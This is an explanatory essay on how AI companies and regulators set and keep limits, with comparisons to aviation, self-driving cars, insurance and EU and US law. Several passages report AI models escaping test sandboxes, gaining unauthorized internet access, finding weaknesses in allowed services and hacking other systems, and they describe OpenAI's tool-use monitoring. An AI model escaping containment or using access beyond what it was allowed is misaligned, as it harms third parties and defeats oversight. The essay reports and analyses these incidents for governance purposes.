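AI companies mostly set their own limits. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its ability to hack into software. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. This limited who could use the model and for what, but did not reduce its capabilities.

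Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Anthropic's Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. If the trend continued, other companies would have models as good at exploitation by about November, whether or not Anthropic kept Mythos restricted.

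On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the general public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had replaced a limit on who could use such a model with a limit on what users could ask it to do. The new limit is more useful to most customers, but someone with access may be able to disguise a request, while someone without access can't make one.

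The original restriction on this class of model lasted about two months. Commercial pressure may have ended it, but those months also gave Anthropic time to build safeguards and organizations in Project Glasswing time to make repairs. Anthropic gained from a general release and decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. It could still restore the restriction, because it runs the model on computers it controls, but by then customers would have built products that depend on the model.

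### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's experience shows how hard it can be to restore a limit after it fails. In July 2026, its models escaped from a sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access during tests, after someone gave them internet access by mistake.

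OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation and a monitoring system that examines what models do with their tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The company says the security work also caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

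Despite these changes, a research model exploited a configuration mistake in September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October without live internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI has also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

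A limit can fail even when the company wants to keep it. When OpenAI cut off internet access, it kept connections to a few services for measuring performance, logging and checking identities. When it told its agents to look for weaknesses, they found some in nearly all of these services, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026). The company has since patched these weaknesses and tightened its network rules, but in October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems.

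The ban on internet access will last until OpenAI considers its other safeguards strong enough. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions. All three are part of the company, which would benefit from faster research.

OpenAI may find a limit on internet access during training easier to keep than a limit on its products, because it doesn't take away a feature customers pay for, such as a Dot's ability to use websites. The limit does make researchers' work less convenient, and it may make the finished model less capable.

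OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent, which helps it finish difficult tasks but can also lead it to do things nobody authorized.

OpenAI would find it easier to hold back if its rivals did too, because, as in the race model, a company that slows down alone helps its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies, though agreement might be difficult. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training costs less when paying customers can use the freed computers, so OpenAI's restraint that month may not show what it would do with computing power to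 spare.

### Who inside a company would notice

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies commonly state when a company will halt development and how it may revise the policy. A company can therefore weaken a limit without breaking its own rules by changing the conditions attached to it. Outsiders will see the change if the company publishes both versions, but they may not know whether staff applied either one.

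The leading companies have started to let outsiders assess them from inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the groups that will examine its models and safeguards. They can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic has given six METR staff access much like an employee's and has no veto over their reports. These assessors could reveal that a company had loosened a limit, but they cannot force it to restore the limit.

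Employees may notice sooner, but they have to feel free to say so. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. As the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers dispute this and fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI denies that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

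Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026). Staff have debated keeping future models for internal use only. That would stop criminals from simply buying access, but the companies would lose the revenue from selling access to those models.

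Keeping a model internal would do much less about a model that misbehaves on its own. The company would still want to use the model for research and programming, where it may have access to valuable code and powerful computers. Anthropic also says that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The models that reached Hugging Face were in internal testing at the time. An internal model is also harder for outsiders to monitor. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European law, covers models it has released to others but only some risks from internal use.

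### Liability and insurance

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to keep a limit even when nobody is watching. The company in the earlier example widened its scope for $100 million, despite a 2% chance of a $10 billion accident, because it expected to bear only 30% of the harm. Suppose the law required it to carry $5 billion of insurance. An insurer that knew the true risk would charge at least $100 million for the extra cover, which would cancel the gain.

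Insurance would also make the company pay a premium every year, whereas an uninsured company has a 98% chance of paying nothing and may persuade itself that the accident won't happen. An insured company that reduces the risk can ask for a lower premium. The insurer also has a reason to ask about any change in scope, though it can't check what the company fails to report.

However, insurers have little data on rare accidents with new technology. If an insurer estimated a 2% risk at 0.2%, it might charge only $10 million, and the company would widen the scope with the insurer's approval. An insurer might also exclude the worst accidents from the policy, which would leave victims to seek compensation from the company's own assets.

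Verdict reports that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows self-driving cars on public roads without a safety driver. While a car drives itself, the Act moves legal responsibility from the human driver to the manufacturer, insurer or software provider. The people who choose the car's limits are then more likely to pay when those limits are too loose. Tesla argued after the Delray Beach crash that the driver decides where to use Autopilot, but a company can't rely on that argument when its car is legally driving itself.

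The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles. These must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones. Authorization lets the government keep an unsafe car off the road instead of relying only on liability for the harm it does.

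### Permits that depend on evidence

California has not always required companies to meet a measured safety standard before approving a wider driverless service. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) describes the rules as of September 2025. A company itself certifies that its cars can drive safely in the domain it has named, and the DMV can revoke the permit if the cars operate outside that domain.

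The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The Public Utilities Commission issues four permits, based on whether a safety driver is present and whether passengers pay. Neither agency had set a minimum level of safety performance for any permit. The DMV did not require companies with a deployment permit to report data, and companies had heavily redacted the first reports under the commission's newer rules. Some of their confidentiality claims had been under review for more than three years.

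California has demanded stronger evidence from Waymo after its cars' failures than it did before them. Waymo could certify its own cars to get onto the freeways, but under the state's November 2026 order, it must prove to the DMV that they can handle construction zones before they return.

SFCTA proposes requiring the evidence earlier. Its framework has five stages, and a company moves up by driving a minimum distance and staying below set rates of crashes and other problems:

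| Stage | Cars per 250,000 residents | Hours | Area | Top speed | Miles needed to enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | 100 | Any | Nearly anywhere | 65 mph | None |
| Driverless pilot, no fares | 50 | Evening | Mainly quiet residential areas | 25 mph | 2 million with a safety driver |
| Commercial 1 | 100 | Evening | Mainly quiet residential areas | 25 mph | 1 million driverless |
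| Commercial 2 | 500 | Midday and evening | Outside the city center | 35 mph | 2 million driverless |
| Commercial 3 | 1,000 | Any | Nearly anywhere | 65 mph | 5 million driverless |

Driverless cars could use freeways only in the final stage. The crash limits are placeholders based on national averages for human drivers, including 75 injuries per 100 million miles. Limits on other problems become stricter as the service grows. For example, the limit on obstructing emergency workers falls from 7,000 incidents per 100 million miles in the driverless pilot to 200 in the final stage. A regulator could move a company back a stage or revoke its permit, but would have to explain its decision.

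The early stages cover too few miles to show much about injury rates. A company whose cars injure people as often as human drivers do would average 0.75 injuries in the million miles before commercial service. It would have a 47% chance of causing none, but a single injury would put it over the limit. A company twice as dangerous would still have a 22% chance of causing none over the same distance.

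SFCTA distinguishes between managing risk and proving safety. Its framework mainly manages risk, by keeping the fleet small and slow while evidence builds up. In a simulation, an invented company called Omicron had one minor collision in its first 309,000 driverless miles, a rate of 324 per 100 million miles and well over the limit of 132. The hypothetical regulator let Omicron keep operating on condition that its rate fell every quarter, and the rate was back below the limit about six months after the collision.

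The choice of measures matters as much as the thresholds. The framework counts crashes, long unplanned stops, obstruction of emergency workers and cars that someone has to retrieve. It might not count a Waymo that drove through a closed construction lane and left without hitting anyone. A regulator would need to add such events to the list once it learned of them, and keep some power to act on dangers that aren't on it.

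San Francisco can't impose the framework itself, because California regulates driverless cars at the state level. A city might also set the thresholds too strictly, because it has to deal with blocked streets and delayed fire engines while many of a service's benefits go to its passengers and owners. But SFCTA is right that companies don't suffer all the harm their failures cause, and that argument would count against a state regulator that relied too heavily on a company's own assurances.

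### Laws for AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A fine deters a company only if the company expects to pay it. Suppose a company with €20 billion of turnover could gain €400 million by breaking the rules, and the maximum fine is €600 million. Breaking the rules is profitable on average unless the company expects at least a two-thirds chance of paying the full fine. Losing access to the European market could cost it much more. A regulator that can restrict access may therefore have more influence than the fine suggests, if companies believe it would use that power.

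The Commission may soon test its powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts such testing as research. If they are right, the law covers the products that companies sell but not the testing in which some of the most serious incidents began.

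The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares proposals members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Neither would override stronger state laws.

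| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main control | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Other powers | Evaluations, and blocking dangerous models | The same, plus limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Liability | Not its main approach | Developers liable for unintended actions that harm third parties |
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Not law | Discussion draft |

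Requiring outside approval before release would take the decision Anthropic made about Claude Fable 5 away from the company. But that approval would come too late to prevent harm during training or testing. Evaluators inside the company would be closer to these harms, and liability to third parties would cover victims such as the operators of Australia's Medicare portal.

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it, while Anthropic's restriction on its most capable class of model lasted only about two months. A regulator that needed a new law for each change in AI would always be late, so Congress would probably have to let it revise the conditions itself, as the FAA did when it raised the diversion-time limit for twin-engine airliners from 120 minutes to 180.

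### Whether limits only buy time

Skeptics argue that a limit on a valuable system only delays the wider use its owner wants. The history of airliners and AI agents offers a good deal of support for this view. The FAA let twin-engine planes fly farther and farther from airports over 30 years, and Anthropic took two months to release a Mythos-class model generally.

But a delay can be worthwhile if people use it to reduce the harm. Suppose a model can exploit flaws in common software, and releasing it today would cause $200 million of expected harm. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, waiting two months cuts the expected harm to about $126 million, and waiting six months cuts it to $50 million. If nobody fixes any flaws, the expected harm stays at $200 million however long the company waits.

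OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which advanced AI may briefly help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. It calls for giving defenders the best tools and fixing old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI sells such tools, but its advice still makes sense because these repairs would protect people even after attackers gained access to similar models.

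Developers also need to use the time to improve the model and check whether the improvement worked. While its largest run was on hold, OpenAI trained at a smaller scale to gather more evidence of alignment before continuing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would become safety cases, which set out the evidence that a risk is acceptably low. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring behavior nobody has seen before.

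A deadline is a poor way to end a pause, because the date arrives whether or not the necessary work is done. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* instead makes stronger safeguards a condition for releasing the company's first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI suspected on 7 August that the model had reached that level, confirmed this on 1 September and had released the model by 11 September. Five weeks may have been enough to finish strengthening the safeguards, since the company had started in July. But OpenAI both set the condition and decided that the safeguards met it.

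A limit can do more than buy time when the law sets the condition for exceeding it. Three decades after the first exception, the FAA's 2007 rule still required special approval for a twin-engine flight more than 60 minutes from an airport. Airlines could fly much farther, but only with engines that met a stricter standard than before.

A limit can also last because crossing it would cost a company money, and this doesn't require the company to care more about safety than it does now. An airline that ignored its permitted diversion time might save fuel on one flight and lose the right to fly the route. A company that had to buy insurance for harm its agents caused to strangers might decide that some of the agents' permissions weren't worth the premium.

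This protection depends on someone finding out that a limit was broken. An airliner's route is easy to check, and manufacturers have to track engine shutdowns. An agent can cross a boundary on a company's computers, or on a stranger's, without leaving public evidence. As with the Medicare breach, months may pass before the victim finds out. A penalty has little effect on a company that expects nobody to notice the violation.
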